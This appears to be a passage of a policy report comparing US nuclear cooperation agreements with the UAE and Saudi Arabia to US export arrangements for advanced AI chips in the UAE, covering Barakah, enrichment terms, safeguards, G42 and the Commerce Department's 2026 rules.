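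In return, the United States promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, a weaker commitment than the guarantee Iran had wanted in the 1970s. It also agreed not to withhold its consent for commercial advantage. The UAE asked for the advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain, because a country that cannot reprocess may otherwise have to store its used fuel indefinitely. American officials liked the idea too, since it would take plutonium out of the Middle East. If a European plant separates that plutonium, the UAE cannot take it back without further American agreement.

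Another article states that nothing in the agreement affects either country's right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This let the UAE say that it had kept the right to enrich and had voluntarily chosen not to use it. That distinction matters to governments that resent the division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

### Barakah

The UAE bought the four reactors at its Barakah power station, on the coast 230 kilometers west of Abu Dhabi, from South Korea. The first unit produced power in August 2020 and the fourth in March 2024. A joint venture between the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) refinanced the project for $2.4 billion in 2023, according to World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates*.

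The four reactors have a net capacity of 5,348 megawatts and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, the World Nuclear Association reports. Running without a break, they would produce

5,348 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 46.8 million megawatt-hours a year, or 46.8 terawatt-hours.

The Barakah reactors produced 40 terawatt-hours in their first full year together, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant completes first year of full fleet operations*. That is about 85 percent of their maximum output, a good result for new reactors that have to stop periodically for refueling.

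Reactors of this size also make a lot of plutonium. As a rule of thumb, a light-water reactor produces 200 to 250 kilograms for each gigawatt of electricity it generates continuously for a year. Barakah's output averages about 4.6 gigawatts, which implies around a tonne of plutonium a year, or well over 100 significant quantities. The plutonium stays in the used fuel unless the fuel is reprocessed, so the ban on reprocessing limits the danger far more than any term governing the reactors.

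The UAE relies on other countries for fuel, as it said it would. South Korea's KEPCO Nuclear Fuel designed and made the first 12 cycles of fuel for Barakah and has confirmed that it will supply six more, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026). This gives South Korea direct leverage over the plant. To use fuel deliveries to enforce the UAE's promises, the United States would have to work partly through South Korea, much as it needed French and Canadian help to pressure South Korea in 1975.

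Barakah has also been attacked. In May 2026 a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost its outside power supply. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA mission later found that the operators had responded effectively. A supplier can use an agreement to require guards and fences, but not to protect a power station from a regional war.

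### Who else made the promise

Obama told Congress in 2009 that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region, but within a few years his administration had stopped treating it as a general rule. In 2011 it wrote to Congress that it favored deciding case by case, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023), and in December 2013 it confirmed after a review that partners would not all have to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The agreements Washington signed in those years do not support the claim in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* that the United States insisted on the Gold Standard for more than a decade.

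Only Taiwan has followed the UAE in ruling out enrichment and reprocessing, in an agreement signed in 2013. It had already given up both under American pressure in the 1970s, so the new agreement mostly restated old commitments. By Menton's count, only these two of the 26 current agreements meet the standard. Kerr and Nikitin's list shows that eight other partners without nuclear weapons have signed new or renewed agreements since May 2009: Australia, Vietnam, South Korea, Norway, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Some of them may not have refused to make the promise, because Washington may not have pressed all of them for it.

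Vietnam accepted a weaker commitment in 2014. The preamble to its agreement states that it intends to rely on the international market for fuel instead of acquiring sensitive technology, but this is a political intention and isn't legally binding. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the agreement legally bars Vietnam only from enriching material it receives under the agreement. If Vietnam bought uranium and centrifuges elsewhere, it could start enriching without violating any binding term, although American officials could still cite the preamble in objecting.

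South Korea kept the question of enrichment open in 2015 by agreeing to a commission that could discuss it. Saudi Arabia resisted a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing for more than a decade, then signed an agreement without one. Some older partners, including India, Japan and the Euratom countries, have advance American approval to reprocess, so a government that Washington asks to renounce reprocessing can easily complain of unequal treatment.

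### A norm, or a reason to buy elsewhere

Supporters of the Gold Standard want to make giving up enrichment and reprocessing a normal condition of nuclear trade. If most newcomers accept it, a government that refuses has to explain why it wants an expensive plant it does not need for fuel. A ban is also easier to verify than a limit. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant have to decide whether several kilograms of missing plutonium are a measurement error, but in the UAE any reprocessing would be a violation. An exception for one country can also weaken other countries' promises, either formally, through a clause like the UAE's, or because governments become less willing to keep restrictions that their neighbors have escaped.

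Nephew, a former American official who worked on sanctions against Iran, accepts that the spread of enrichment and reprocessing is dangerous but doubts that this demand is the best way to prevent it. He argues that it adds to American exporters' obstacles, though he does not blame it for the decline of the American nuclear industry. Miller's concern about losing leverage over buyers who go elsewhere also applies here. A government can also go back on its promise. Nephew would rather have wider access for inspectors, backed by sanctions on countries that pursue enrichment or reprocessing after signing an agreement.

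One reply is that some recipients diverted American help to weapons even under the looser terms of the past. Russia and China also have their own reasons to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime. It would lose those fuel sales if its customers made their own. Some analysts think American conditions hardly affect reactor sales, because foreign competitors win by offering better financing.

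Strict terms did not stop the UAE from signing with Washington, building a large nuclear power station or getting fuel. But the UAE bought its reactors from South Korea, so American companies did not get the main contract, though Nephew notes that many reactors built by foreign companies use American technology. The UAE's good record also does not prove that its promise not to enrich or reprocess restrained it. As in the statistical studies, countries that accept such a promise differ from those that refuse. The UAE had decided against enrichment before it signed, and Taiwan had given it up decades earlier. Neither case shows that Washington can obtain the promise from a government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb.

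The UAE's promise not to enrich or reprocess could still matter if the country later decides to do either. The agreement expires in December 2039 unless both governments agree to extend it, and the Barakah reactors should still be running then. The UAE will enter talks on an extension with four working reactors and years of operating experience, so it will need American approval less than it did in 2009.

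## Saudi Arabia, 2026: looser terms and competition among suppliers

In July 2026 the United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia that neither bans enrichment and reprocessing nor requires the Additional Protocol. The usual defense is that a supplier that insists on strict terms loses the sale to Russia or China, along with its influence over the buyer.

Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* traces the talks back to 2009. They repeatedly failed over enrichment and reprocessing, the Additional Protocol, and the role of American industry. Washington gave way on the first two and obtained a preference for American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent President Donald Trump a joint memorandum on the agreement. As a senator, Rubio had written a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both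 of the conditions on which Washington gave way.

### Trump's conditions and the review in Congress

Trump approved the agreement on July 16 (Office of the Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on July 20 and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on July 22, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026).

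On July 23 Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. He also insisted on no enrichment on Saudi soil, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026). The agreement's text contains neither condition and provides a route to enrichment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait for Trump to back down. On August 24 the administration sent Congress the agreement as originally drafted.

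White House officials still say that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them in public. Trump could still enforce the condition by delaying the agreement or the export licenses that follow it, but Saudi Arabia would not be breaking the agreement by refusing to join.

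The 90-day review has run past November 22 because long recesses do not count. In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the deal (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced another in October, allowing a Senate vote after November 29 (Krakoff, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*).

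In early December 2026 the agreement was not yet in force, and senators expected to vote before December 13 on a resolution to block it (Jerusalem Post, *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*). The resolution had little chance because Republicans controlled both houses until January, although some, including Senators John Kennedy and John Barrasso, had expressed concerns about the deal. AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later in December.

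Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Congress has added restrictions before, when it made export licenses under the American agreement with China depend on certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions. Trump could veto a similar law for Saudi Arabia.

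### A route to enrichment

The agreement lasts 30 years. As soon as it takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense, how well the IAEA could safeguard it, and what proliferation risks it would create. Saudi Arabia may then enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments agree in writing. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent. If the governments complete a second study, the limit would rise to just under 20 percent, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

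The text that the Arms Control Association quotes leaves the decision on enrichment to a later written agreement, so it does not support Nuclear Engineering International's description of Trump as having consented upfront. The Carnegie Endowment expects that working out the details would take a long time and involve further restrictions. The United States has therefore kept its legal veto over enrichment of the uranium it supplies, but it has given up the UAE-style ban, which would have spared a future administration from having to refuse.

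The veto may also matter less than it appears. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could start its own enrichment program after ten years or find another foreign partner. A negative finding would then delay enrichment without preventing it. Supporters could answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich under safeguards, so a ten-year wait is better than no agreement.

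Outsiders cannot check the ten-year provision because it may be in one of two side letters that the administration shared with Congress but kept classified. Reporters also connect the letters with the preference for American companies. Senators can read the terms in private, but they cannot discuss them fully in public before they vote.

### Which places inspectors can visit

The administration negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, and its Board of Governors must approve the arrangement before any cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia would have 180 days to give the agency a list of the "covered sites" where US–Saudi nuclear activities take place, with a description of every building. It would update this information each year. It would also report its nuclear imports from the United States and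 its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Any enrichment, reprocessing or fuel production under the 123 agreement would have to happen at a covered site.

This goes beyond Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement, but only at those sites. The table compares the arrangement with the Additional Protocol.

| What inspectors may want to check | Under the Saudi arrangement | Under the Additional Protocol |
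|---|---|---|
| Buildings at a covered site | Access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there | Short-notice access |
| Centrifuge research that uses no nuclear material | No access | Access |
| Uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone | No access | Access |
| A suspected secret site | No clear right of access | The agency can request access |
| Traces of nuclear material in the environment | Samples at specific locations | Samples at specific locations and over wide areas |

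If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia must consult the IAEA on how to resolve it. The consultation could lead to more access, but Saudi Arabia has not promised any. Iraq did most of its secret enrichment work in places that inspectors were not visiting, and the Saudi arrangement would leave inspectors with much the same problem. The administration's assessment describes the arrangement as added protection against diversion, which is a more modest aim than detecting a hidden program.

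Mines may look like a minor omission, since a 2022 international survey called Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Low-grade ore is a serious obstacle to making reactor fuel, because a large power reactor needs roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year for each gigawatt. A bomb takes much less. If the leftover uranium still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, the natural uranium required for one significant quantity is

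25 kg ÷ (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 6,100 kg,

or about 6 tonnes. A government that wanted a weapon could afford to mine that much at a loss.

Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible." There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it was slow to accept full safeguards, and kept its Small Quantities Protocol while an Argentine company was building its first research reactor. The Council on Foreign Relations asks why Saudi Arabia should not join the 144 states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association thinks the administration's unclassified assessment does not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia has refused to do so.

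### An enrichment plant as a black box

According to press reports, the United States might build and run the enrichment plant itself if the study supports one. In such a "black-box" arrangement, the host country gets enriched uranium from a plant on its territory, but the supplier's staff install, operate and repair the centrifuges and keep local personnel away from them. Proposals for American-run data centers abroad would similarly give the host country the output without access to the technology.

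The United States has never supplied enrichment technology, in a black box or otherwise, to a country without nuclear weapons. Urenco, the European company whose centrifuge designs Khan took from a contractor, runs a black-box plant in New Mexico, where it enriches uranium and keeps its technology secret from its American hosts. The plant shows that a black box can work commercially, but it provides little evidence about security in Saudi Arabia, because the United States already has nuclear weapons and has no reason to seize the plant.

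Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia would get fuel from an American-run plant without learning how to build centrifuges. American operators would also notice an attempt to raise the enrichment level, probably sooner than visiting inspectors would. If the realistic alternative is a Saudi-run plant in ten years, the American-run one looks safer.

Critics doubt that the technology would stay secret. Saudi officials would take part in the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need information about the plant's design, and Saudi Arabia would have to describe the plant to the IAEA. This information would not be enough for an engineer to make a centrifuge, but it could shorten the work of a government also seeking help elsewhere. The administration acknowledges in its assessment that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls, so sensitive information might spread beyond the country.

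Seizure is a more serious risk. In Iran, a hostile government inherited an American research reactor with too little fuel for a bomb, but an enrichment plant would be far more useful to a weapons program. Its capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU), and fuel for one gigawatt of reactor capacity takes roughly 100,000 SWU a year. Saudi Arabia has planned two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, so a plant that fueled them would need a capacity of about 280,000. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 SWU. In principle, the plant could do that work in

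5,400 ÷ 280,000 × 365 days ≈ 7 days.

A government that seized the plant would need much longer in practice. It would have to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment, using staff the Americans had never trained, and it could easily wreck many of the machines. Departing American operators might also disable them, given enough warning. But the 5 percent limit would offer no protection, because it only restricts how the operators run the plant, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to higher levels.

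The plant would also need protection from attack. Yemen's Houthi movement has struck Saudi infrastructure, and the drone strike at Barakah in May 2026 showed that the region's nuclear sites can be targets too. It's also unclear which American company would supply Saudi Arabia with centrifuges, and this may delay the plant longest. The United States has too little enrichment capacity for its own needs, and its law ends imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028.

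### Whether Russia or China would have made the sale

Steptoe, a law firm, makes the usual competitive argument that if the American agreement collapses, Saudi Arabia will probably turn to China or other suppliers that have imposed fewer restrictions. AGSI likewise mentions greater influence over the Saudi program as a benefit of the deal.

The argument is plausible for reactors. Saudi Arabia has asked Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO, but no American company, to bid on its first two power reactors. But the Saudi government could have bought from these suppliers at any time while it was refusing Washington's terms, and it has not started building a power reactor with any of them. It may have been in no hurry, or it may have wanted closer ties with the United States more than it wanted reactors. In either case, Washington could have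 held out for longer.

The argument is weaker for enrichment, which was Washington's main concession. Neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have called for an Additional Protocol before members export enrichment or reprocessing technology. Rosatom also has fuel sales to protect. Pakistan is a possible exception, since it has centrifuges and does not belong to the group, but American reactor terms would do little to prevent Pakistani help.

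The guidelines are not binding, and they contain an exception. Until a buyer brings the protocol into force, a supplier may accept "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement that the agency's board has approved. The administration could argue that its bilateral arrangement qualifies because it also needs the board's approval. But the exception covers buyers that are working to bring the protocol into force, and Saudi Arabia has not said that it is. If the United States interprets the exception loosely for Saudi Arabia, Russia and China can do the same for their own partners.

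In exchange for easing its terms, the United States obtained a preference for its companies. In November 2025 the two governments declared that American companies would be Saudi Arabia's nuclear "partners of choice" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 123 agreement commits Saudi Arabia to "Qualified Suppliers," chiefly companies that hold or have applied for an NRC license or have Department of Energy funding or authorization. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says this largely shuts out foreign competitors. The main beneficiary would be Westinghouse, which could build its AP1000 reactors in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises jobs and exports along with "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation."

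The preference may not be firm. The two governments can add any company to the list of qualified suppliers by written agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) cites press reports suggesting that one side letter would also let Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies that offered better terms. The Bush administration also expected its looser terms for India to bring reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the U.S.-India agreement took effect in 2008.

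The concession also causes problems outside Saudi Arabia. The UAE can ask to revisit its agreement under the equal-terms clause. Trump has sought a 15- to 20-year suspension of enrichment in Iran, which Iran will find easier to refuse if Saudi Arabia might have an enrichment plant much sooner.

### Who exports reactors

Russia dominates the export market. In mid-2024 Rosatom was building about 20 reactors abroad, including four each in China, Egypt, India and Turkey. France's EDF was building two in Britain. China has built power reactors abroad only in Pakistan. South Korea has completed the four reactors at Barakah and in 2025 won a contract for two in the Czech Republic. No American company was leading the construction of a reactor abroad in mid-2024. The four American exports that Miller counted in 2017 were AP1000s in China, all finished by early 2019.

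The ban on enrichment and reprocessing that the UAE accepted cannot explain most of Russia's sales. China, Egypt, India and Turkey ordered 16 of the 20 or so reactors, and all four had 123 agreements with the United States at the time, none of which contained the ban. Other American conditions, such as consent rights, may have made Russian offers more attractive, and India's liability law put off American companies.

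Barakah is an even better test, because the UAE had already accepted the strictest American terms when it chose a builder in December 2009. South Korea's KEPCO beat a joint bid from the American company General Electric and Hitachi of Japan. KEPCO was also subject to American rules, because its reactor was derived from an American design and needed American export approval. It won mainly because it offered a lower price and had a recent record of building reactors at home.

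### Klein's warning about regulation

In February 2026 Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, claimed that the United States had lost its lead in nuclear technology because of overregulation, and presented this as a warning for AI. His claim was about regulation in general, whereas the dispute over Saudi Arabia is about export conditions, and either could be harmful without the other.

Klein is partly right about construction in the United States. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC ordered changes to reactors already under construction, which made them slower and more expensive to finish. But electricity companies had started canceling orders several years earlier, as demand grew more slowly than they expected and borrowing became expensive. With few new orders at home, American manufacturers lost the practice and the suppliers that an exporter needs.

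The effects were visible at the Vogtle power station in Georgia, where the first two AP1000s in the United States entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders started before the detailed design was complete, and factories delivered defective modules. A South Korean company, Doosan, made the reactor vessels. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 during construction, and the owners of two more AP1000s in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Regulators added to some of the delays but did not cause most of them.

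Financing gives Russia another advantage. Russia lent Egypt $25 billion, about 85 percent of the expected cost of four reactors. In Turkey, Rosatom owns the power station and will recover its investment by selling electricity. A private American manufacturer cannot make such offers without government backing, which can matter a great deal to a buyer. South Korea, for example, depended on Export-Import Bank credit in the 1970s.

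If nuclear power is a warning for AI, the warning is about factories, skilled workers and capital at least as much as rules. Looser export conditions would not have made the Vogtle reactors in Georgia cheaper. The Arms Control Association expects American reactors in Saudi Arabia to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. If the reported exception for better foreign offers is real, Saudi Arabia could keep its route to enrichment and still buy its reactors from another country.

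## The United Arab Emirates, 2023–2026: American AI chips and the conditions on them

Section 123 requires an agreement between governments before a company exports reactors or nuclear fuel, but no American law requires one for AI chips. The nearest counterpart is a series of arrangements with the UAE, which accepted the strictest American nuclear terms in 2009. The arrangements are a corporate investment backed by assurances to both governments, an intergovernmental framework, export licenses and a federal rule. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework the "Gold Standard" for AI cooperation and cites the 2009 nuclear agreement as evidence that the country can be trusted with American technology.

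### Export licenses and the Microsoft investment

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports partly by sorting countries into groups. From November 2023 it required a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in several of these groups, including D:4, which covers missile-technology concerns. The chip controls applied to the UAE because it was in D:4, a classification that had little to do with AI.

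The main American worry about chips in the UAE was China. According to Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, the license requirement for companies based in China dates from November 17, 2023, and applies wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company could not avoid it by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, but it could still rent computing time on chips that someone else owned there, unless the owner's license prohibited this.

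In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centers in the Middle East and elsewhere. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, oversees G42, which reportedly had ties to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and Microsoft said the companies had developed the deal "in close consultation" with the US and UAE governments, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

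The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy, it sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and American lawmakers and national security officials contributed to it. The embassy's summary does not explain who checks compliance or what happens after a violation. Microsoft can learn a lot about G42 through its board seat, but it is G42's investor and business partner, so it has less reason than an independent inspector to report a problem.

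Microsoft also imported chips for its own data centers in the UAE. It reports that licenses from the Biden administration let it accumulate computing power equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, after substantial work to meet the licenses' cybersecurity and national security conditions. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, according to AFP's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Microsoft planned to use Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips, so the number of chips it ships should be far lower.

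### A 5-gigawatt campus and 35,000 chips

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced a framework for technology cooperation. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a 1-gigawatt AI data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The full campus would need nearly as much power as all four Barakah reactors can supply. The UAE would invest in digital infrastructure in the United States, and the campus would meet "robust US security standards." The governments promised to set up a joint working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

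The Commerce Department's four-paragraph announcement does not specify the security standards, the number of chips or who would operate the data centers. The embassy describes the campus as "built and operated with leading US technology companies and G42," which leaves open how much of it G42 would run. Both governments have announced the commitment to invest in America, but without a schedule or a penalty for missing it.

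Just before the visit, the Trump administration had announced that it would scrap the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of chip limits that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. G42 still needed a license to buy chips under the 2023 requirement. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delays that followed to concerns in several parts of the American government, including concerns about the UAE's relationship with China. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until it had pressed the UAE to make the investments it had pledged.

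In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) reported that BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors building AI infrastructure in the Gulf, called on the department to publish the requirements.

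Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio the 5-gigawatt campus would hold

35,000 × (5,000 ÷ 100) = 1.75 million chips,

so G42's license covered about 2 percent of the plan. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador confirmed that a first batch had arrived, without saying how many it contained.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

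Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets in the 2026 war. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video. Just Security reports that satellite images showed construction continuing there, though the war had almost certainly slowed it.

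The UAE had attracted data centers with cheap energy and fast construction. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months on average before the war, compared with about two years in the United States. A six-month delay would make the UAE roughly four months slower than the United States.

A Just Security analysis combined such a delay with a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year, or $5 million for every $1 billion invested. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States. The analysis calls the assumptions relatively conservative, but they were made before anyone could measure the full effect of the war. The UAE also depends heavily on foreign engineers, who may leave or refuse to come.

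The war therefore weakened the commercial case for the campus but strengthened the UAE's political position in Washington. The United States valued the UAE's support against Iran, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated that the promised chips had not arrived.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule that moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, which has the most favorable access to license exceptions. The rule took effect on July 10, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The UAE also left group D:4, and BIS does not enforce the general chip license requirement for countries in A:5. Without a special provision, any company in the UAE could have bought advanced chips without a license, except those covered by other controls, such as Chinese companies.

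BIS included such a provision. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips going to the UAE still need a license unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
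- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers may receive. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule states no role for the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export license applications.

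G42 and Core42 will not have to apply for continued approval if they become American companies by the April deadline. In September, Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reported that G42 was in early talks about bringing in American majority owners or creating a new American entity, but had not made a final decision.

The rule mainly widens access to license exceptions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), which cautions against press reports that military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware no longer need licenses. Approved buyers also remain subject to Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous uses and users, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Just Security therefore went too far in writing that the rule gave the UAE government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the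 most advanced American AI technology. The practical change for G42 was still large, because it no longer had to apply for a license and accept the conditions that came with it.

### Which conditions remain

The table lists the conditions that officials, companies or journalists have described. A condition marked "lapsed" no longer applies to new shipments to approved buyers. The July rule does not address conditions on chips that companies had already received under earlier licenses, and those conditions may still apply. Humain is in Saudi Arabia, so the rule did not change its license.

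| Condition | How much is public | After the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American companies help operate the campus | The embassy describes a shared role, without giving terms | The rule does not require an American operator |
| Security standards | Officials have announced that they exist but not what they require | The license conditions lapsed; the framework's general promise remains |
| Reporting to the Commerce Department | Officials have announced the requirement but not the details | Lapsed, though ordinary export records are still required |
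| Limits on remote use by Chinese companies | Just Security reports that the licenses contained them | Lapsed; a rule of November 2026 created a new limit |
| Emirati investment in America | Both governments have announced the commitment | The UAE reaffirmed it in July |
| Tracking of chip use by G42 | American and Emirati officials have described it | It was voluntary, so the rule did not affect it |

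The tracking project, which G42 calls a Common Operating Picture, is meant to show American officials in real time who is using G42's chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it "incredibly positive" but said it was voluntary. The project could partly replace the lost reporting requirement, but because it is voluntary, G42 could presumably end it without violating a license. Officials would also need outside checks before they could rely on a system run by the company.

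### New limits on Chinese customers

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored a limit on remote access for Chinese companies, this time in a public regulation. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that will provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The control applies to data centers "wherever located" and also covers an operator that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

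BIS placed the new control in Part 744, which the July rule kept in force for approved buyers in the UAE, so the control should apply to G42. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its score is

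1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips. A data center can provide up to that much compute to companies from the restricted countries without needing a license. Data centers that an operator has linked to work as one count together. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators, though they would find it harder to train a large model on scattered chips.

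The new limit addresses one of the main objections to the July rule, but it depends on what the exporter or operator knows about its customers. BIS expects companies to investigate who directly or indirectly owns those customers. A Chinese company that hid behind a foreign intermediary might still evade the limit, and American officials would find it harder to notice if they no longer received regular reports from the data center.

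The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS considers these five countries unusually likely to let chips be diverted, and the UAE is not among them.

### How the legal form differs from a 123 agreement

Compared with the 2009 nuclear agreement, the chip arrangements give the American government more freedom to change its mind and impose fewer written obligations on the UAE.

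| Feature | UAE nuclear agreement of 2009 | AI chip arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | The full agreement | The rules in full, but only summaries of the framework and license conditions |
| Minimum terms in law | Nine conditions | No comparable list; officials decide case by case |
| Review by Congress | 90 days of session | No advance review |
| Duration | 30 years | No end date for the UAE's status; G42's approval expires in April 2027 |
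| Inspection | The IAEA, with American checks if that breaks down | No published right to inspect data centers |
| Military use | Forbidden | The UAE's armed forces may receive AI chips |
| Passing exports on | Only with American consent | Needs a license unless an exemption applies |
| Remedy for breach | The United States can stop exports and demand items back | The United States can restore license requirements or block new exports, but has no published right to recover chips |

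The nuclear and chip terms differ on military use because of what each government wants. The nuclear terms keep civilian technology out of weapons work, but the United States wants the UAE's armed forces to become more capable and easier to work with, so it has no reason to demand that they avoid AI. Washington's main concern with chips is who else might use them. The chip terms address this by requiring every end user to be on the approved list, which resembles the nuclear rule on passing exports to a third country.

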